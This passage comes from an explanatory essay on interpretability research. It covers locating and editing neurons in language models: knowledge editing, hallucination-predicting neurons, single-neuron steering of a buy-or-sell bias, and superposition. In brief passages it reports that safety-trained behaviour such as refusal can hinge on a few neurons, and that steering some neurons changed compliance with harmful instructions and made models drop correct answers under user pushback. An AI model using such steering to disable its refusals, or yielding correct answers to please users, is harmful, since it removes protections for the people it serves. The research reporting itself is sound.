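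Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same question in the same model and found that the mistake depends on the prompt's format. The model always answered wrongly when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always correctly when it used a plain question followed by "Answer:". When Sandoval copied activations from the plain version into the failing one, copying the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer, but copying the MLP output at that layer didn't. If that's right, a search limited to MLP neurons would miss an important part of the cause.

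This preprint needs to be read with caution. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model was set to always choose its highest-scoring token, so the repeated runs should give the same answer and count as little more than one trial. Sandoval also says in one place that the repair needs all 32 attention heads and in another that any eight of the even-numbered ones are enough. Of five pairs of decimals, only two produced the mistake in the failing format, and the repair worked on just one of those.

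The finding about formats is simpler and probably more useful. An engineer who only wants the right answer to this question can reword the prompt without looking at any neurons.

### Editing stored facts

A model may also be wrong because it has stored false or outdated information. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) tried to find the neurons that express particular facts in BERT and to change those facts by editing the neurons. They gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the correct word.

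Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording and not to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used several phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which left about four neurons per fact on average. Setting these neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31%.

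To change a fact, they edited the neurons' output vectors. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the vectors for the old and new answers, each selected neuron's output vector becomes

$$d_i' = d_i - \lambda_1 e_{\text{old}} + \lambda_2 e_{\text{new}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the change. Whenever the neuron is active, it now pushes the model away from the old answer and towards the new one. This made the model give the new answer for about 34% of the facts they tested. Editing random neurons never did. So the selected neurons clearly had something to do with the facts, but the edit failed about two times out of three.

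Later methods got the model to repeat the new answer much more reliably by changing a whole weight matrix in an MLP block. ROME, one of the best known, makes a small coordinated change to the output projection of one layer, which alters the output vectors of many neurons at once. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, used activation patching to find the layers that seemed to hold facts and gave this as the reason for editing there.

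Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in this way helps someone decide where to edit it. For many facts in GPT-J, an open language model, they measured how much restoring each layer's activations brought back the correct answer, and how well an edit at that layer worked. The two measurements were almost unrelated. Edits could succeed in layers where patching did little to restore the correct answer, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the patching results for that fact.

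This makes sense because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the old answer's logit is 3 higher than the new answer's, an edit that adds 5 to the new answer's logit will change the output, whether the edit is in the layer that retrieved the fact or a later one. Patching shows which layers carry the information in a normal run, but an edit only has to outweigh that information by the final output, and edits in many layers can do so. Hase and colleagues studied layers, not single neurons, but the same reasoning applies to neurons.

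A successful edit may also change less than it appears to. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of search on grammar and found neurons for patterns such as "this" with singular nouns and "these" with plural ones. Suppressing these neurons shifted the words' probabilities, but often not enough to change which word was more likely. If the method finds such neurons for grammar as easily as for facts, "knowledge neuron" is probably a misleading name. Niu and colleagues argue that the neurons store patterns in how words appear together rather than knowledge.

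They also tested whether edits by methods such as ROME carried over to related statements. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto". A model whose knowledge had changed should also complete "Toronto is the capital of" with "Canada", and still give the new answer when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. Edited models often failed such tests.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that even the direct successes of editing had been overstated. Earlier tests usually gave the model the correct beginning of the answer when checking each next token. If the model got the first token wrong, the test still supplied the right one before checking the second, whereas in real use the model has to continue from its own mistake. When edited models wrote their answers normally, success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier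 reports. The methods did worse still when edits were made one after another, and they failed drastically by 1,000 edits.

These results mean that researchers have to test a neuron-level repair in normal use, with the model writing complete answers to reworded and related questions. The results cover several editing methods, so they don't show that changing four neurons is worse than changing a whole matrix.

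### Neurons that predict false answers

Correcting facts one at a time would be impractical if the model hallucinates, or confidently gives false outputs, whenever it lacks a fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched six language models for neurons associated with hallucination in general.

They asked each model trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting uncertainty. For each answer they measured the size of every neuron's contribution relative to the output of its MLP block. In the notation used earlier, neuron $j$ scores

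$$c_j = \frac{|h_j|\,\lVert d_j \rVert_2}{\lVert \sum_i h_i d_i \rVert_2}$$

They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the false answers from everything else. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights were the "H-neurons". Larger contributions from these neurons predicted a false answer. They made up less than 0.1% of all neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

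Using these few neurons, the classifier detected false answers to new trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 83.6% in Gemma-3-27B. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56.1% and 65.2%. Most of the classifiers also worked on questions about medicines and other things that Gao and colleagues had made up, where any confident answer is false. But the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1% on these questions, below the 50% expected from guessing.

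Researchers disagree about how well detection carries over to other subjects. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on the others.

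The gap might partly come from their choice of tasks, which included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. If a model often wrongly answers "yes" on one task and "no" on another, neurons that are more active when it answers "yes" would predict mistakes on the first task and correct answers on the second. This could explain why some detectors did much worse than chance on a new task, with an AUROC as low as 0.21. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest instead that different subjects involve different, conflicting mechanisms.

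Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models and found that detection worked, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia in Gemma 3 4B. But which neurons the classifier selected depended heavily on the sample. Across three sets of questions, 19 of 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out.

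The penalty makes this likely. If two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier can use either one and gains almost nothing from using both, so the penalty removes one more or less arbitrarily and might remove the other on slightly different data. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons originally selected stayed at the top of the ranking. Nine neurons can therefore make a good detector even though hundreds of others carry the same information.

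### Suppressing the neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified by multiplying their activations by factors between 0 and 3. They mainly measured compliance rather than factual accuracy. For example, they tested whether a model answers a question about the colour of a cat's feathers, accepts misleading information in the prompt, gives up a correct answer when the user objects, or follows a harmful instruction. The models generally became more compliant as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons make a model more likely to give people what they ask for, but wrote that simply suppressing or amplifying them isn't enough for effective control.

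Other researchers then tried to make models more accurate by suppressing such neurons, mostly without success. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment with three models, setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect in Gemma 3 4B, but suppression lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they suppressed random neurons from the same layers. They treat this as support for the claim that the neurons have a causal effect, which may be fair, but suppressing them didn't help the model make fewer mistakes.

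The most thorough of these tests is *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026), which studied three medical language models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions. A linear probe on one layer detected wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.767 and 0.863, better than several other detection methods, including one based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. For Llama, the probe scored 0.863 and the token-probability method scored 0.764.

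The probe worked better with carefully selected neurons than with random ones when it used fewer than about 50, but by about 300 a random group did equally well. In Llama, a probe on 500 random neurons from the layer scored 0.859. The information was evidently spread over much of the layer.

Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the activations of the selected neurons while the model answered questions it hadn't seen during the selection. They did the same with random neurons and compared how much the output moved:

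| Measurement | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change from steering selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change from steering random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The interval for the difference includes zero, so the selected neurons may have had no advantage. Even at the top of the interval, the advantage would be less than 0.01. The chance of a correct answer also stayed flat as the steering strength increased. The team compared targeted steering with controls in each of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

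Some of the 16 tests included too few wrong answers to be likely to detect an advantage for targeted steering. Llama gave only 89 wrong answers on one set of questions, and only a fifth of the data was available for testing, which left about 18. The lack of a significant advantage is more convincing on the harder sets, where there were hundreds of wrong answers. The team limited the length of the answers and intervened mainly in one layer at a time, so a method that changed several layers together might do better.

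There is at least one more hopeful result. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references and looked for separate groups of neurons that predicted mistakes in each part. They used a selection method that copes better with correlated neurons, and repeated it on 20 samples to keep only the neurons it chose consistently. Then they set each group to zero and measured accuracy on the part it was meant to improve:

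| Part of the reference | Unchanged model | Its own group suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy improved by about six percentage points for titles and authors, but fell for years and venues. With about 100 references in each condition, six points is about six references. The advantage over random neurons had a p-value of 0.062, just short of the usual standard for significance. Suppressing the "authors" group also had the side effect of reducing title accuracy from 76.3% to 69.1%, although suppressing the "title" group improved authors and years as well as titles. I'd want to see this repeated on a larger sample before relying on it.

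### How a neuron can predict an error without causing it

Suppose a neuron responds to unfamiliar names. Half the questions in a test contain such names, and the model answers 20% of these correctly, compared with 80% of the others. If we predict a mistake whenever the neuron is active, we will be right 80% of the time. But the model makes these mistakes because it never learned the facts. Setting the neuron to zero doesn't supply those facts, so accuracy may not change.

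Suppressing a neuron that contributes to an error can also make little difference. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, later layers can get it from the others. The results with random groups of neurons suggest that this redundancy is common for the signals that predict wrong medical answers. It makes wrong answers easier to detect, because almost any few hundred neurons will do, but harder to change by altering only a few neurons.

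How researchers select the neurons also matters. The score that Gao and colleagues used measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction, so a neuron that raises the right answer's logit by 1 can have the same score as one that lowers it by 1. The classifier then picks the neurons most useful for prediction. An attribution score for a particular wrong answer is a better starting point for a repair, because it estimates whether the neuron raised or lowered that answer's logit. Failed attempts to steer H-neurons are therefore only indirect evidence against Transluce's procedure.

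Some of the failures might also come from measuring the wrong thing. If these neurons make a model guess when it should answer "I don't know", suppressing them should produce more refusals, not more correct answers. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that replaced false answers with refusals would get no credit, and one that refused questions it could have answered correctly would lose accuracy. A better test would count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, because reducing false answers could be valuable even if the number of correct ones stayed the same.

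Detecting errors is useful even without a way to repair them, since a system can send suspicious answers to a person or check them against a search engine. How useful it is depends on the number of false alarms. If the detector built by Vankadaru and colleagues were set to catch 90% of Llama's wrong medical answers, only 41% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. That is about twice the 21% error rate among all of Llama's answers, but a person checking the flagged ones would still spend more than half the time on correct answers.

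### Compared with fine-tuning on corrected examples

The usual way to repair a model is to collect questions it gets wrong, write correct answers, and train it further on them, which doesn't require knowing which neurons were responsible. The training can adjust attention as well as MLP neurons, and can use many examples at once to find a change that works for all of them. For the decimal mistake, an engineer could generate thousands of correctly compared pairs of numbers in an afternoon, train the model on most of them, and test it on the rest.

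Fine-tuning also has side effects. A model trained only on decimals might start treating version 9.11 of a program as older than version 9.8, or get worse at something unrelated. It could also learn the format of the training questions and fail when somebody phrases a question differently. Fine-tuning therefore needs the same checks as suppressing neurons. The advantages of suppression are that it takes seconds, needs only one example of a wrong answer, and is easy to undo.

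For correcting many facts, recent evidence favours fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) found that many earlier editing studies had underestimated fine-tuning because they trained the model on one correction until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, which tended to overwrite the earlier ones. Going through all the corrections repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, worked much better. With well-chosen weights to train, fine-tuning outperformed specialised editing methods and handled 100,000 corrections. The researchers chose those weights by testing different locations in the model, without interpreting any neurons.

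Looking inside the model can still improve training. In the experiments on comparing numbers in different notations, most models became more accurate when fine-tuning also trained their internal activations to represent the comparison correctly than with ordinary fine-tuning. This method used a probe on the activations as a whole, not descriptions of single neurons.

Neuron descriptions might be most useful for choosing training data. If the decimal mistake comes from dates and Bible verses, the engineer should include numbers that look like them, along with real dates and verses so that the model doesn't forget how to order those. Someone without the descriptions might not think of this. But none of the three studies that failed to reduce wrong answers by suppressing or steering neurons compared those methods with fine-tuning on the same mistakes. To show that using neurons is worthwhile,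 researchers would need to fix the same errors both ways, with similar effort, and compare the results on new questions and unrelated tasks.

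## Changing a model's behaviour by turning neurons up or down

Steering mostly failed to make models hallucinate less, but it can change some other behaviours a great deal, even through a single neuron. The simplest method adds a constant $\Delta$ to one neuron's activation at every token, in the prompt as well as the reply, and leaves the weights and the prompt alone:

$$h_i \to h_i + \Delta, \qquad \text{output} \to \text{output} + \Delta\, d_i$$

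Multiplying the activation of an inactive neuron changes nothing, but adding a constant $\Delta$ to a neuron's activation directly adds $\Delta$ times its output vector to the residual stream, whether or not the neuron would have been active.

### One neuron and the choice between buying and selling

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used this method to change how readily five open language models recommend buying shares. They gave each model equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and made it choose between buying and selling. They scored the model's bias as

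$$\pi = \frac{\text{buys} - \text{sells}}{\text{buys} + \text{sells}}$$

A score of 0 means equal numbers of each, and 1 means the model always buys. Qwen3-8B scored +0.575, so it chose to buy about 79% of the time on balanced evidence.

The team first used gradients to narrow down the candidate neurons. For each candidate, they used half the companies to find the constants that should produce a range of target scores, then tested those constants on the other half. They chose the neuron with the smallest error. In Qwen3-8B this was neuron 4099 in layer 23, but two neurons in layer 25 were nearly as accurate and could also move the score across its whole range, so the model doesn't have one special neuron for this bias.

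Adding −11.44 to neuron 4099 changed Qwen's score from +0.575 to −0.010. In Llama 4 Scout, adding −4.43 to a different neuron changed the score from +0.623 to −0.026. These two doses aren't comparable, because activations have different scales in different models. Larger doses could take Qwen from almost always selling to always buying, and in all five models the score moved steadily in one direction as the dose increased.

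The neutral dose changed 29.6% of Qwen's decisions, nearly all of them from buy to sell. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, a dose of +3.55 changed 21.1% of decisions but lowered the score only from 0.095 to 0.010, a net change of about 4% of decisions. Most of the changes must have cancelled each other out, with roughly 13% of decisions going from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model always chose its highest-scoring token. A small change early in a long chain of reasoning can probably lead to either answer. For this model, the neuron gives much better control over the average recommendation than over any particular one.

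A model that ignored the news and answered at random would also score near 0. To rule this out, Park and colleagues varied the mixture from all bad news to all good news. The unmodified Qwen started to favour buying while the news was still negative on balance. With the neutral dose, it switched when good and bad news were about equal, and it responded to changes in the mixture about as strongly as before.

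### What else changed

The team then ran each model on seven tests of general and financial ability at three doses, meant to produce scores of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The largest drop was 1.60 points, for Qwen on the test of classifying the tone of financial news. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for the 105 comparisons.

Qwen's accuracy also rose on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 points as the dose pushed it further towards selling. Nobody had aimed for this improvement, and we wouldn't expect it if the "investment bias" neuron affected only investment decisions. Lowering the neuron's activation may make the model more sceptical in general, which helps on this test but might not help elsewhere.

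The ability tests also used fairly small doses. In a later experiment, Qwen searched companies' earnings calls before making a recommendation, and the dose needed for a neutral score was −34.42, three times the earlier one. This dose increased the share of searches that looked for bad news by 88% compared with the unchanged model. The model then opened more negative passages and cited more negative material in its report. The ability tests don't show how a dose this large affects general ability.

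### Why the dose matters

Too small a dose does nothing, and too large a one turns the output into repetition. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tries to predict where these limits lie. Each later block normalises the residual stream before reading it, which discards the vector's length and keeps its direction. So the important quantity is how far the dose turns the residual stream towards the neuron's output vector. If $r$ is the residual stream before the dose and is at right angles to $d_i$, as Liu found to be roughly true for most neurons, the alignment after the dose is

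$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{\Delta}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

$B$ is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the residual stream. If $r$ has length 50 and $d_i$ has length 1, then $B$ is 50. A dose of 5 gives an alignment of 0.10, a dose of 16 gives 0.30, and a dose of 75 gives 0.83.

In Liu's terms, the trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the output breaks down. Under the "control-window law", a neuron can control a behaviour coherently if and only if its trigger is below its ceiling.

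Steering neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B can make the model multiply instead of add. On prompts of the form "a+b=", the model adds correctly until the alignment reaches about 0.3, then starts giving the product. At about 0.75, the output begins to break down. In Qwen3-4B, steering neuron 347 in layer 25 switched the replies to all 12 English prompts tested into Chinese, and did so even when the prompt asked for English only. For each neuron, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer with a similar $B$, and none produced the behaviour.

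The switch to multiplication did not appear in the first six tokens of the reply at any dose tested. In the middle of the window, it appeared at the eighth token. A test that checked only the next token would have missed it.

This account also explains why a fixed dose can give misleading results. A dose of 20 gives an alignment of 0.37 when $B$ is 50, which is inside the arithmetic neuron's window. When $B$ is 10, the same dose gives 0.89, which is above the ceiling in most models. A researcher who tried only that dose might conclude that the second neuron can only break the model. A dose can also be too small to reach a trigger, which might happen when a weakly active neuron is multiplied by 3, as in some of the hallucination experiments.

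### Leverage and reach

Liu defines leverage as how strongly a dose moves the model's internal state, or how high the neuron's attribution score is. Reach is the coherent change in behaviour that follows. Liu gives two reasons why a neuron can have high leverage and no reach, or the reverse.

One reason is the length of the output vector. Suppose two neurons in a layer have output vectors in the same direction, but the second is four times as long. Its gradient is also four times as large, so a gradient ranking places it much higher. But its $B$ is a quarter as large, so it reaches the ceiling at a quarter of the dose. Both neurons can turn the residual stream equally far before the output breaks down, so the second neuron's higher gradient means only that it needs a smaller dose.

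The other reason is that a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Write $c$ for the alignment and suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's preference for multiplication over addition is $M = -1 + 10c^2$. At $c = 0$ the slope is zero, so the neuron's gradient score is zero, as if it had no effect. But at $c = 0.35$, $M$ is about +0.2 and the model multiplies. Liu argues that neurons that control a behaviour often write in a direction that has almost no immediate effect on the answer, but that later layers amplify once it is strong enough. In a group of 61 neurons, a simple gradient ranked the arithmetic neuron last. The neuron that switches the language was in the bottom few per cent.

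Most neurons with low gradients probably control nothing either, so this isn't a reason to look for them. Ranking by the curvature of $M$ instead of its slope picked out neurons in Qwen that had no effect when Liu tested them. Liu also limits the claim to simple gradients for the next token, so it may not hold for integrated gradients or RelP. Park and colleagues started from neurons with high gradients and found several that worked very well, but their models were choosing between two answers with equal support, and a small change may be enough to decide such a choice.

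### How well the law predicted

Liu acknowledges that the law is close to a definition, since "coherent control" just means that the behaviour changes before the output breaks down. The law is useful only if someone can work out the trigger and the ceiling in advance. Liu estimates the ceiling from the weights, one run on ordinary text and a correction for each family of models. In seven of the eight models tested, the output broke down at an average dose of 1.4 to 1.8 times $B$, but in Gemma 3 it broke down at only 0.31 times $B$. Liu has no such calculation for the trigger and estimates it from the type of behaviour.

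Safety-trained behaviour such as refusal can also depend on very few neurons. Liu recorded predictions about whether each of 15 neurons connected with such behaviour could exert coherent control, then tested them. Eleven of the predictions were right. Predicting "yes" every time would have got ten right, because ten of the neurons could exert coherent control.

The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 without the last fifth of the layers. Liu considers this the more important result, but guessing 0.84 for every neuron in the seven similar models might have worked nearly as well, since their average ceilings are all between 0.81 and 0.87.

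Two of the wrong predictions were about neurons in the last layers of Qwen models, where no coherent dose changed the behaviour. Liu doesn't count these against the law, because a behaviour that never changes has no trigger to compare with the ceiling. Excluding them follows from the rule Liu set beforehand, but it makes the law hard to refute. For now, the law is probably most useful for choosing doses, because measuring them in units of $B$ makes results from different neurons comparable.

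The law may also depend on the model's design. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Liu found that this keeps a single neuron's alignment at 0.19 or less, below any trigger in the study. Yet Park and colleagues used one neuron to move Gemma 4 12B's score across nearly its whole range. Either Gemma 4 doesn't have the same limit, or a choice between evenly matched answers has a much lower trigger.

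### Choosing a set of neurons

Many tasks need more than one neuron. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help or hinder a model on multiple-choice questions. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron raises the probability of the right option compared with the three wrong ones. A neuron that makes all four options more likely does not get a higher score for it. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they shuffled the options of each question in three ways and added up the scores.

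They did this for five questions per task. They discarded neurons that seemed helpful on one question and harmful on another, then kept the 100 best and 100 worst. To improve the model, they doubled the activations of good neurons and set those of bad ones to zero, changing 100 neurons in total, or 0.03% of the neurons in LLaMA 2-7B.

Across four tasks, this raised LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by an average of 16.7% of its original value, enough to turn 60% into 70%. The best earlier method, which looks only for helpful neurons, raised it by 8.9%, and changing random neurons raised it by 0.7%. In LLaMA 2-13B the gap was smaller, with a gain of 9.2% against 6.6% for the earlier method. Doing the reverse, to make the model worse, had a much larger effect and reduced LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by 51.4% of its original value.

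Changing only good neurons in LLaMA 2-7B raised accuracy by 14.3%, and including the bad ones added just 2.4 points, although Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the bad neurons. They also tried every mixture of good and bad neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best. This tuning probably accounts for some of NeuronLLM's lead over the earlier methods, which supplied only good neurons and so had no mixture to adjust.

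Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, looked for the smallest set of units that is sufficient to produce a particular output. They used units from a replacement model instead of MLP neurons. In a replacement model, easier-to-interpret parts trained to imitate the original computation replace some of the original parts. For a given prompt, the method makes many slightly edited versions and records each unit's highest activation across them. It then goes through the units in order of their contribution to the output, holding each one at 6.5 times that highest value. It keeps a unit if this preserves the original next token in more of the edited versions, and stops when the token is preserved in at least 90% of them. Finally, it removes any unit the set doesn't need.

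In Gemma-2-2B, the sets contained an average of 1.53 units for film-review sentences and 2.82 for factual statements. When the team altered the prompts, holding these units fixed at tuned values preserved the output about 92% of the time for both types of text. Doing the same with the top three to ten units from an ordinary attribution ranking preserved it 31–50% of the time.

These sets can force an output, but they may not explain how the model normally produces it. If a unit directly raises the logit of "Paris", holding it far above its normal range could make the model write "Paris" after almost any prompt, including those where the unit normally plays no part. Yu and colleagues warn that too high a multiplier would only show what a single unit prefers to output. But they chose 6.5 mainly because it gave good results on their measure, and the average set of 1.53 units suggests that a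 single unit was often enough to force the output.

### Adjusting the doses together

The best strength for adjusting one neuron can depend on how strongly others are adjusted. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found this in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* when they steered Llama 3.2 3B to translate English words into French. They tested some of the 16 units with the highest estimated effects, alone and in pairs. Some lowered the right answer's logit despite their high estimated effects, and the best results for a pair sometimes required different strengths for the two units.

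Their method, DSI, therefore chooses the units and their doses together. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not MLP neurons. The team gave the model 100 prompts with ten worked examples each and 100 with none, and measured the average difference in each unit's activation. They estimated each unit's effect by multiplying this difference by a gradient, corrected in much the same way as in RelP. They started with the units that had the highest estimated effects and improved the set in up to 50 steps, changing the doses and swapping units while keeping the total below a fixed limit.

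Steering 64 units, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 1–28% to 86–98% across three models. The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital and picking the fruit from a list. With one common multiplier and no step-by-step improvement, average accuracy was 53–74%, so the estimates alone helped but fell well short of the full method. For many tasks, 4 to 32 units were enough, and the results often matched those from a prompt with ten examples.

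The main baseline was the function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, inserted at one layer. Even at the best layer for each task, function vectors averaged 33–63% in the two models where the team could use them. But DSI adjusts its doses on labelled examples of the task and function vectors aren't trained, so training may explain more of the difference than the small number of units does.

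DSI also only had to get the first token of the answer right. Steering longer text took many more units. AxBench tests whether models can work a given concept into their replies while staying fluent and following the instruction. On this benchmark, DSI performed about as well as recent methods that change every coordinate, and it needed around 1,024 units to reach its best performance. Many of the units weren't specific to a concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 successful sets of 256 units and found that 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets.

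### Compared with a prompt

Asking the model to behave differently is much easier than finding the right neuron. Park and colleagues tried three prompts on the buy-or-sell task. One told the model what earlier tests had found about its bias, one told it to act as a neutral analyst, and one hid the company's name. The table converts the bias scores into the percentage of decisions that were to buy, so 50% is neutral:

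| Model | Unchanged | One neuron | Told about bias | Neutral analyst | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 49% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 55% | 51% | 84% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50% | 50% | 93% | 67% | 65% |
| Mistral 24B | 49% | 49% | 100% | 75% | 83% |

The last two models were already neutral, so their dose was zero. The prompt told them, correctly, that they had no strong bias, and Mistral then chose to buy every time. This shows that prompts can have erratic effects, but the team had adjusted the neuron's dose to bring the score to zero, while each prompt had a fixed wording. Trying 20 wordings per model would probably bring the scores much closer to zero.

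The neuron's advantage was more convincing in long documents. Park and colleagues matched a "be bearish" instruction and a dose of −42.34 to have the same effect on Qwen at about 550 tokens, then added unrelated earnings calls until the text was about 16,000 tokens long. The instruction's effect faded steadily, but the neuron's didn't. This makes sense because the model receives the dose at every token, while the instruction becomes a smaller part of the text.

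Yu and colleagues compared their method with prompting by trying to make Gemma-2-2B complete English sentences in Chinese. Holding their chosen units fixed worked for 89.4% of the sentences, compared with 60.4% for prompting. The steered text was slightly closer in meaning to the English and had a much lower perplexity (251, compared with 1,162), although the figure for prompting is extremely uncertain. Even 251 suggests rather awkward text. Gemma-2-2B is a small model from 2024, and a current chat model would probably write Chinese far more reliably when asked.

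### Compared with a direction or with fine-tuning

In most steering methods, the vector added to the residual stream doesn't belong to any particular neuron. Contrastive Activation Addition, for example, takes the average difference between activations on two opposite sets of examples and adds it at one layer. Representation Engineering can add such vectors at many layers. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, both methods could bring all five models to a neutral score, as the single neuron could. None of the three had the widest range in every model. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, both vector methods could produce any score from −1 to 1, while the neuron reached only −0.818 to +0.615.

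The single neuron had slightly fewer side effects. Out of 105 comparisons on the ability tests, it caused no significant drops, while Contrastive Activation Addition caused four and Representation Engineering caused two. This difference might not appear with another behaviour or neuron.

The team also points out that their method edits one number per token, while the others edit thousands. This difference matters less than it sounds, because the neuron's output vector then changes thousands of coordinates of the residual stream. Steering one neuron also adds a direction, but one chosen from the fixed list of output vectors that training produced. If researchers could search all directions equally well, they would do at least as well as by searching that list. The list is useful in practice because it is finite, so researchers can test its vectors one at a time.

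These experiments didn't try neuron steering and fine-tuning on the same behaviour, so it is less clear how the two compare. The obvious advantage of steering is that an engineer can change the dose for each request, whereas fine-tuning for a cautious investor and a bold one means training twice. But a constant dose acts on every token regardless of context, so the neuron that makes Llama multiply would do so even for someone who wanted a sum. Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave differently only in certain situations. To do the same with a neuron, an engineer would need a separate way to detect those situations and switch the dose on.

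## Whether a single neuron mixes unrelated meanings

Turning down the neuron behind Qwen's preference for buying shares also raised the model's score on a test of common misconceptions. That side effect was welcome, but engineers should expect many unwelcome ones if a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues analysed. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts, the neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too, including one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

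An engineer who knows this neuron only as a "cat neuron" might switch it off to fix a mistake about cats, without realising that this could make the model worse at recognising cars. If most neurons are like this one, predictions based on brief descriptions will often be wrong.

### How two neurons can store five features

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and co-workers trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The networks used superposition when the features were rare.

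A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a network has to store five features with only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. The two activations define a plane, and the network can give each feature an arrow of length 1 in that plane, with the arrows 72 degrees apart:

$$f_k = (\cos 72k^\circ,\ \sin 72k^\circ), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
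|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Snow | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Violins | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Maps | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can check for a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's arrow. If a picture contains only a cat, the scores are 1 for cats, 0.31 for cars and maps, and −0.81 for snow and violins. If the later layer ignores every score below 0.4, it detects only the cat. This also works when any of the other four features appears alone.

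The network can make mistakes when features occur together. A cat in the snow gives activations of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and 0 + 0.59 = 0.59. The score for cars is then 0.62, while cats and snow score only 0.19 each, so the network detects a car and misses both the cat and the snow. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". Features with neighbouring arrows, such as cat and car, don't cause this error. When they occur together, each scores 1.31 and every other feature scores below zero.

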